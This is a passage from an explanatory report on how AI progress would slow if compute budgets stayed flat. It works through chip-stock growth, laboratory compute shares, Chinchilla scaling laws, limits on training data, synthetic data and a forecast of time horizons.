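years = log(total increase) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, a hundredfold increase takes log 100 ÷ log 1.49 = 2 ÷ 0.173, or about 11.5 years. The table compares this with the recent fivefold trend and the older estimate of 30% a year.

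| Yearly growth factor | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (recent trend) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.49 (flat budget) | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.3 (flat budget, slower chips) | 8.8 | 17.6 | 26.3 |

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a training run with 100 times the compute of Grok 4 (July 2025) would arrive in mid-2028. If the budget had stayed at Grok 4's level, that run would arrive in early 2037 with chips improving 49% a year, or in early 2043 with chips improving 30% a year. If weaker demand slowed chip improvement from 49% to 30% a year after two years, the run would arrive in early 2042, 16.5 years after Grok 4.

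Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario close to a flat budget. After disappointing progress, developers finish the clusters they are already building and then stop raising investment. Investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030, compared with $200 billion in the median scenario. Price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year in both scenarios.

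At the 2023 price of roughly $34,000 per H100, including servers and networking, $30 billion buys about 880,000 chips, which can perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. By the start of 2029, the same money would buy 4.2 times as much computing power, enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. This fits the published scenario, in which the first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2029, only a year later than in the median scenario.

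The delay is short because budgets are still rising for most of that time. Once investment is flat, the next tenfold increase in compute takes almost nine years at 1.3-fold growth a year. A forecast that ends in 2030 would therefore miss most of the effect.

### The stock of chips

For the world's stock of AI chips, the calculation has to keep track of old chips as well as new ones:

stock next year = surviving stock + spending × price-performance

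Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that this total tripled during the year. Buyers therefore added about 13 million in 2025.

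Suppose yearly spending stays at its 2025 level. With price-performance rising 49% a year, the same money buys 13 × 1.49 = 19.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, almost doubling the stock to 39.4 million. In 2027 the same money buys another 28.9 million, and the stock grows 1.73-fold. The table extends the projection to 2029, in millions of H100-equivalents, with each year's growth factor in brackets.

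| End of year | Flat spending, no retirements | Flat spending, 20% retired a year | Spending halved, no retirements | Spending halved, 20% retired a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 39 (1.97) | 35 (1.77) | 30 (1.48) | 26 (1.28) |
| 2027 | 68 (1.73) | 57 (1.62) | 44 (1.49) | 35 (1.36) |
| 2028 | 111 (1.63) | 89 (1.55) | 66 (1.49) | 49 (1.41) |
| 2029 | 175 (1.58) | 135 (1.52) | 98 (1.49) | 72 (1.45) |

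If the stock instead kept tripling every year, it would reach 1.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, nine times the total under flat spending without retirements.

The stock grows quickly at first because so much of it is new. At the end of 2025, it was only about 1.5 times the past year's purchases. If purchases grow 49% a year for a long time and no chips retire, the stock approaches about three times the latest year's purchases (1.49 ÷ 0.49). This one-time rise doubles the stock relative to purchases. After that, both grow 49% a year.

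This doubling equals 1.7 years of chip improvement. It lets the world's stock grow a hundredfold in 9.9 years, compared with 11.5 years for a single run on a fixed budget. A laboratory that buys the same dollar value of chips every year gets a similar benefit if most of its chips are new. A laboratory that rents its chips does not, because it pays for all of them every year and can add computing power only as rents fall.

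Halving spending almost exactly cancels the doubling. If no hardware is retired, the stock then grows 1.5-fold a year from the start, and by the end of 2029 it is 44% smaller than it would be with flat spending.

These growth rates depend much more on the share of the stock that is new than on the stock's size. Epoch AI's sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, but an error that affects the stock and the purchases equally leaves the growth rates unchanged. If half of the stock had been new instead of two-thirds, first-year growth would be 1.75-fold instead of 1.97-fold.

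Spending actually rose in 2026, so the table describes a counterfactual. Freezing spending at the end of 2026 instead changes the result little. If the computing power sold in 2026 was 2.5 times that sold in 2025, the stock would have reached about 52 million H100-equivalents, and flat spending would still increase the stock 1.9-fold in 2027.

### How much retirements matter

A retirement rate of 20% a year corresponds to an average chip life of five years. Epoch AI used the same average in an earlier estimate of Nvidia's installed computing power, as a midpoint between two very different failure records. Chips on a supercomputer with 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs ran for about 2.9 years between failures. The failure rate during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s implied about nine years between failures for each chip. Both figures may understate how long chips last, because owners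 can repair some failed chips. But owners may also retire working chips that cost too much to run.

A constant retirement rate removes too many chips in the first few years, because it applies equally to new and old chips. If lifespans instead vary around five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI assumed, few of the chips bought in 2025 retire before 2029. The stock then reaches about 161 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, compared with 175 million without retirements and 135 million at the constant rate.

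Even if every chip sold by the end of 2025 had been retired by then, the stock would be only 20 million smaller than without retirements. This is also a reasonable test for frontier training, which stops using chips sooner than other work does. Epoch AI found that developers published the last frontier model trained on a given chip design a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for recent designs.

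Epoch AI's sales database does not subtract retired chips, because they make up a small part of a fast-growing stock. This omission causes a larger error on a flat budget, where the stock grows more slowly. A 20% annual retirement rate lowers the stock by 9% in the long run if purchases triple every year, but by 29% if they grow 49% a year.

### Taking a larger share of the stock

Frontier training can grow faster than the world's stock for a time by using more of it. The compute available for final training runs depends on several shares:

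final-run compute = world compute × laboratories' share × research share × final runs' share

The research share is the part of a laboratory's computing used for research and development, including training, rather than for serving customers. A final training run, unlike an experiment, produces a model that the company releases.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest frontier developers used at the end of 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which add up to about 6.1 million.

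The laboratories' share of compute should be measured against chips in operation, which lag behind sales. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats delays from half a quarter to two quarters as plausible. The laboratories' own totals are also uncertain. DeepMind's could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The five laboratories probably used somewhat less than half of the world's compute.

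If their share rose from 38% to 100%, their computing power would grow 2.6-fold, equal to 0.6 years of growth at fivefold a year (log 2.6 ÷ log 5). In practice, they could not take the whole supply. Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose what Facebook and Instagram users see. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the rented supply. A rise to 80% would equal a little under half a year of that growth.

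A single laboratory has more room to increase its share of the world's compute than all five together. OpenAI used about 11% of the operating stock, so it could grow 4.6-fold by taking half of the world's compute. But some of that growth would reduce its rivals' shares. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This raised Anthropic's share of world compute without changing the combined share of the five.

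The leading laboratories are already using up this reserve. The compute spending that Epoch AI found at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster than the world's computing capacity, which grows 2.6-fold a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the laboratories' compute is growing even faster than their spending.

Flat spending across the industry would exhaust the reserve sooner. If the five laboratories' compute grew fivefold in 2026 while world spending stayed at its 2025 level, they would need about 31 million of the roughly 34 million H100-equivalents running worldwide by the end of the year. The laboratories would also have to raise their own budgets that year, so a laboratory with a flat budget could not use this reserve.

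### Moving research compute into final runs

A laboratory can also enlarge its final training runs by reassigning chips it already uses. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI did not release. They also estimate shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending.

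A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can copy methods that others have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's true share could be lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed spending leaves out its own research hardware.

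These percentages measure spending, and final runs may have a larger share of the operations because they use chips more efficiently. If final runs reach 30% utilization and experiments 15%, 9.6% of the spending pays for about 18% of the operations. The spending share is still the better figure for estimating the reserve, since a chip moved from an experiment to a final run would work at the final run's higher utilization.

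Raising the share of research compute used for final training runs from 9.6% to half would make those runs 5.2 times as large, which is about one year of fivefold growth. None of the three companies came close to half, which suggests that they expect to gain more from experiments than from larger final runs.

Laboratories could also shift compute from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so moving everything to research would roughly double research compute, but it would also end most of the revenue that pays for the chips. Research had a larger share in 2024, so OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction.

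| Reserve | Share before | Share after | One-time increase | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World compute used by the five laboratories | 38% | 80% | 2.1-fold | 0.5 |
| Research compute used for final runs | 9.6% | 50% | 5.2-fold | 1.0 |
| Laboratory compute used for research | 50% | 100% | 2.0-fold | 0.4 |

The first two reserves together would allow an 11-fold increase. That would sustain 5-fold annual growth for about 1.5 years if the world's stock stayed constant, but the reserves would last longer because the stock is growing too. On flat world spending, the stock grows 1.97-fold in the first year, so the reserves have to supply a further 2.5-fold increase (5 ÷ 1.97). In the second year they have to supply a 2.9-fold increase. That leaves a 1.5-fold increase, which covers about four months of the third year.

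A forecast with flat world spending is therefore generous if it allows about two years of fivefold growth. It assumes that laboratories outbid most other users of AI chips and give up almost half of their experiments. They could not repeat either change, because a share that has reached 80% can't double again. Growth in final-run compute would then slow to that of the stock, about 1.6-fold a year at that point. If laboratories later moved chips back to experiments, their next final runs could be smaller than the previous ones.

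### Common errors

Computing capacity would keep growing under flat spending, because a constant budget buys more computing each year as chips improve. Even if spending fell by a third each year, so that buyers added the same 13 million H100-equivalents every year, the installed stock would grow 1.65-fold in 2026, before subtracting retired chips.

**Treating purchases as the stock.** AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for AI development, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year. It attributes a factor of 1.35 to better chips and 1.65 to producing more of them. Removing the 1.65 to model flat production gives the right growth rate for yearly purchases, 1.35-fold, but understates growth in the stock, which would be almost 1.9-fold in the first year, starting from the 2025 figures.

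Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can cause a similar mistake. The unit already accounts for better chips, so a forecaster who multiplies H100-equivalents by the improvement in each chip counts that improvement twice. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of AI chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million, which happens to match the total in H100-equivalents, but the two numbers diverge as chips improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, which amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents.

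Doubling world compute doubles the largest training run only if that run's share of the total stays the same. At 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 22 hours. In nine months, which Epoch AI considers about the longest worthwhile run, the same chips could have done 300 times as much training as Grok 4 required, which equals 3.5 years of fivefold annual growth.

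## Checking whether training data keeps up

A flat budget buys more compute every year, but a developer also needs training data. If it has used all the text it can get, each further increase in compute improves the model less. The developer can estimate how much less with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.

### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

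error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a text. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training data. Their sum is the reducible error.

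Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so with a given amount of compute a developer can train a larger model or use more text, but not both. Each term shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller, so putting all the compute into one of them wastes much of it. The error is lowest when

*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*

Because *a* and *b* are similar, compute-optimal training increases model size and data at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

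Hoffmann and his colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Under an earlier scaling law, ten times as much compute needed only 1.8 times as much text, which would have made data a much smaller problem.

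The fitted constants are less certain than the general rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the position and color of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original, as printed | Original, before rounding | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
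| *a* | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| *b* | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

They found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, and that rounding *b* to 0.28 raised the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the 20 used for Chinchilla. The re-estimate gives about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it, though its value for *B* is imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293.

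### A hundred times the compute on the same text

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. With the original constants as printed, its reducible error is

406.4/(4 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28 = 0.046 + 0.084 = 0.130

The developer then gets 100 times as much compute. It can put the whole increase into a larger model or, if it has enough text, split the increase evenly between model size and data.

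| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error, original fit | Reducible error, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 0.130 | 0.076 |
| 100 times the compute, same data | 40 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 4 trillion | 150 trillion | 0.065 | 0.034 |

In the original fit, the larger model alone cuts the reducible error by 28%, while the even split cuts it by 50%. In the re-estimate, the cuts are 47% and 56%, so a shortage of text does much less harm there. Percentages are a better comparison than the errors themselves because the two fits have different values of *E*.

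Without more text, much of the added compute is wasted. In the original fit, a hundredfold increase in compute on the same text lowers the error only as much as a 9-fold increase would with enough text. In the re-estimate, it is worth a 34-fold increase. A developer on a flat budget would wait 11.5 years for the hundredfold increase. With enough text, it could reach the same error as with fixed data after only 5.5 years under the original fit, or nearly 9 years under the re-estimate.

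Both results extrapolate a long way, since even the starting model is 25 times as large as the largest model in the experiments. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was roughly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as within it.

The formula also can't predict what a model will be able to do. With the original constants, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 16.2% at the starting point to 16.8% with fixed data and 17.3% with the even split. These averages include many routine words, while success at a proof or a programming task may depend on a few difficult steps. The formula also leaves out any training after the model has learned to predict text.

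The formula of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't describe what companies do in practice. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for minimizing training error on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because a smaller model costs less to run, so they need more data than the formula gives.

### How much public text exists

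*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised) gives the most detailed estimate of the supply. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty in each number, the indexed web holds around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

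Not all of this text is useful. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers can train on 10% to 40% of it without making models noticeably worse. The researchers also assumed that training on the same text several times makes it worth three to five times as much. With values near the middle of both ranges, the usable stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match the supply of 400 trillion tokens in log 40 ÷ log 2.4, or 4.2 years. The full model gives a median date of 2028 for this, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Growth in the supply hardly affects the date, since the researchers expected it to be at most 10% a year.

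*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an earlier version of this forecast, in which high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The newer estimate counts much more text because researchers have since found that carefully filtered web pages can train models as well as hand-picked sources can.

To check the current version, a forecaster can compare it with the size of new datasets. A growth rate of 2.4-fold a year implies about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts recent growth slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year. Developers of many leading models keep the size of their datasets secret, but a forecaster can estimate it from training compute:

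compute-optimal tokens = √(20 ÷ 6 × training compute)

Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would correspond to about 41 trillion tokens, well above the 24 trillion projected for 2025. If the largest training run of November 2026 used 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as the fivefold trend implies, it would correspond to 115 trillion tokens. These estimates are weaker evidence than disclosed dataset sizes, because a developer may train on the same text several times or use part of the compute for other kinds of training.

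A compute-optimal training run on the whole usable stock of text would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. A flat budget delays a run of that size from mid-2028 to early 2037, so the text lasts almost nine years longer.

A forecast that holds data constant should therefore specify whether it means the world's stock of text or the developer's dataset. If the world's stock stops growing, a developer on a flat budget can still enlarge its dataset for years. The fixed-data row in the worked example describes a developer that has no more text to add. A developer could reach that point sooner by training smaller models on more text. Villalobos and his colleagues estimate that training with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would exhaust the stock at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which a flat budget would reach in late 2031.

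### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to use more compute on limited text is to go through it several times. Muennighoff and his colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They fitted this formula:

effective data = *U* × [1 + *R\** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**))]

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *R\**, which controls how fast repeated tokens lose value, was estimated at about 15.

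| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a token, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 37% |
| No limit | 16 times | Approaches zero |

In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its error was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

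Repeating the data greatly improves the fixed-data case in the worked example. Suppose the developer uses its hundredfold increase in compute to train a model ten times as large with ten passes over the same 15 trillion tokens. The ten passes count as 7.8 times as much text, and the original fit gives a reducible error of about 0.068, close to the 0.065 with fresh text and far below the 0.094 with a single pass. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the researchers also found that extra parameters lose value when a model is very large for its unique data.

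Training on the same text repeatedly uses compute in place of new data and needs no money beyond the computing budget, so a developer that relies on hardware alone can do it. But the figure of 400 trillion tokens of usable text already assumes several passes, so adding the gain from repetition to it would count that gain twice.

Muennighoff and his colleagues also found that mixing Python code into the training text had the same effect as doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only ordinary language. Leading developers probably can't get this gain anymore, because their datasets already contain a lot of code.

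### What unlimited compute can get from fixed text

In the repetition formula, more passes over the data never make a model worse, but some of the models that Muennighoff and his colleagues trained did get worse after many passes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Their models, trained on only 200 million tokens, overfitted with too many passes or too many parameters, as AlexNet had tended to do.

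The researchers then looked for the lowest error they could reach with unlimited compute. They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that discourages large parameter values, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. With this change, error kept falling as models got larger. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

| Method | Lowest error on 200 million tokens | Data the standard method would need to match it |
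|---|---|---|
| Standard training, many passes | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two errors are extrapolations to models of unlimited size. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method does with 3.75 times as much data. It also answered questions better, scoring 9% higher on average across three tests than the best model from standard training.

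This gain required about 11,000 times as much compute as one pass with a compute-optimal model, which would have about 10 million parameters for 200 million tokens. Each of the five models in the ensemble was 140 times as large and made roughly 16 passes. On a flat budget, chips improving 49% a year would take 23 years to provide that 11,000-fold increase. A single large model with stronger weight decay used about 1,100 times the compute-optimal amount and was worth 2.09 times as much data.

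The researchers found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue at larger scales. But 15 trillion tokens is more than 9,000 times as much, and no experiment at that scale has confirmed that the gains continue.

They also tested the method on a more realistic problem by giving a finished 3-billion-parameter model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The result is less impressive because the standard settings were poor. Using smaller batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each adjustment) raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition or ensembling.

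*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the repetition formula to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. It finds that they outperform models that predict the next word when text is scarce and a developer can make many passes over it.

All these methods replace data with compute. But a developer that relies on them also needs better training methods, so a forecast based on hardware alone should not assume their gains will come automatically.

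### Text that models write

A developer can also use an existing model to write new training text, called synthetic data. Models can already write enough of it. Villalobos and his colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The harder problem is making text that teaches the next model something new.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 what this would cost in compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as the model that writes the text. If the older model reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer, its answers might be as good as those of the larger model. The cost then works out as follows:

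1. The older model has *P* parameters and must produce *T* tokens. Generating a token normally takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so with ten times the usual compute, the text costs about 20 × *P* × *T* FLOP.
2. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, since a tenfold increase in compute is split evenly between size and data.
3. Training it takes 6 × 3.2 × *P* × *T*, or about 19 × *P* × *T* FLOP.

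Writing the text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so total compute doubles. On a flat budget, that means waiting 1.7 years for chips to improve, a much shorter delay than the one from training on fixed text in the worked example.

The calculation assumes that the older model's answers are good enough, and Epoch AI called it very speculative. No developer had yet publicly shown that the method worked for training a leading model from scratch. Models trained repeatedly on model-written text can also lose rare facts and unusual phrasing, a problem known as model collapse.

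Mixing in human text helps prevent this. Kim and his colleagues used one of their models to write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model made fewer errors than the one that wrote the text. This is encouraging, but the models had only 300 million parameters.

Synthetic data mostly replaces human data with compute. It works best where a program can check the results, for example by running generated code against tests and discarding the failures.

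### Images, video and private messages

Public images and video could extend the supply, but the amount they add depends on how many text tokens each image or second of video is equivalent to. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens per image or second, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Some models encode an image as 1,024 tokens, and using that figure would make the total almost 50 times as large without adding any information.

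Epoch AI concluded that images, video and audio might triple the available data. Since the compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of the data, this would allow training runs about ten times as large. It would delay the limit by 1.4 years on the recent trend and by almost six years on a flat budget. Villalobos and his colleagues counted even more tokens of images and video, about 1,650 trillion, but still did not expect them to prevent a data shortage.

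It is less clear whether pictures can replace text. Training on speech and text together has improved some models, but Epoch AI found little research on how much training on one kind of data improves performance on another. A model trained on video may learn a lot about how objects move but gain little skill at writing contracts or proofs.

Private text is another possible source. Villalobos and his colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web would raise the total to 3 quadrillion and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But neither cheaper chips nor a larger budget would remove the obstacles to using this text: several companies control it, much of it is of low quality, and training on people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy.

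### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model generates most of its own data in this training, as a Go program does when it plays against itself.

This can greatly reduce the need for human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions but generated trillions of tokens. If the figures were 50 million and 2 trillion, the model generated 40,000 tokens for each human-written one.

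Human data can still run short. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or never solves it, its attempts all receive the same score, so training can't favor the better ones. A developer therefore needs harder problems as its models improve. Someone has to write these problems, along with a reliable way to check the answers. For work such as software engineering, the model also needs a simulated computer to train on.

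Reinforcement learning thus replaces ordinary text with compute and with problems bought from experts. Suppose the 50 million human tokens consist of 100,000 problems of 500 tokens each, and the model has 400 billion parameters. Generating 2 trillion tokens and training on them takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that costs about $9 million, or $90 per problem. Compute would therefore cost about nine times as much as the problems if experts charged $10 for each one, but less than a tenth as much if they charged $1,000.

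The method also works less well where nobody can check answers automatically. Another model can judge them, but it may reward answers that only look right. Epoch AI also mentions early evidence that reinforcement learning may be limited by what the original model could already produce. If so, developers would still need new human data to teach models abilities they lack entirely.

### How much data competes for money

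Paying people to write ordinary text would be far too expensive. Villalobos and his colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens. At an assumed wage of $30,000 a year, this would cost $300 billion, or about $3,400 per million tokens.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of what such text is worth. In the worked example, training with 100 times the compute on the same 15 trillion tokens would cost about $5 billion. With 30 trillion more tokens, the developer could reach the same error for about $450 million. The extra text is therefore worth about $150 per million tokens under the original fit and about $45 under the re-estimate. If the developer can train on its existing text ten times, the value under the original fit falls to about $12. A book of 100,000 words would then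 be worth between $1.50 and $19 to a single training run, depending on which of these estimates is used.

These values are averages for text that only lowers the general error. Text that teaches a particular skill can be worth far more, and a developer can reuse it in later models. This helps explain why OpenAI has signed licensing agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media, even though their archives are tiny compared with the web. Copyright rules may matter most for books and reputable news, which are among the best sources.

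Even if the prices of such deals, expert-written problems and simulated work environments are unknown, a forecaster can calculate how much they would have to cost to matter. Spending $1 billion a year on data would equal only 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If its total budget stayed flat, a laboratory that moved 10% of its compute money to data would lose about three months of chip progress at 49% a year. Moving half would lose it 1.7 years.

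Data that a laboratory can buy is therefore mainly another investment expense, and probably an affordable one at first. But the cost could grow quickly if each generation of models needs more problems from scarcer experts. A forecast in which spending on data rises rapidly is not a forecast of progress from hardware alone, even if spending on compute stays flat.

In some fields, data is a separate constraint because neither chips nor money can produce it quickly. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that laboratories had measured. A developer that wants similar data on how drugs affect patients has to wait for clinical trials.

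## Estimating how much AI progress would slow

Estimating how slower compute growth would affect AI progress requires a measure of what AI models can do and a rule that relates this measure to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives such a rule for a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

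### From compute growth to time horizons

The derivation combines a formula for ability with a standard economic formula for research:

1. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If better methods double *A*, a developer can reach the same horizon with half the compute.
2. The horizon therefore grows at the rate *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*), where *γ* is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
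3. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, but good ideas get harder to find. In symbols, d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is experimental compute, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find.
4. Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If *A* grows slowly, the top of this fraction pulls ahead and growth speeds up. If *A* grows quickly, growth slows down. It settles where *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*.
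5. If a laboratory always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as the total.

Together these steps give

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, so a fivefold yearly increase counts as ln 5, or 1.61. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates for years, which under these formulas implies that *γ* is constant. Halving the growth rate of research compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

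The researchers estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. The product of the two factors in front of compute growth is then about 0.89, so a tenfold increase in research compute eventually makes the time horizon about 7.7 times as long.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If *γ* is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

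A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, which left the largest ones short of data. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla scaling law raised the share explained to 95%.

The results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. Methods stayed the same within each family, so the results are evidence only for the link between compute and ability. They can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the more disputed half of the rule.

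### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because models can do only shorter tasks at 80% reliability, so more of the progress to one month would have to happen after compute growth slows.

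The delays are longer if *γ* falls as compute rises, which the flattening in the test might suggest. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

### Four months becomes sixteen

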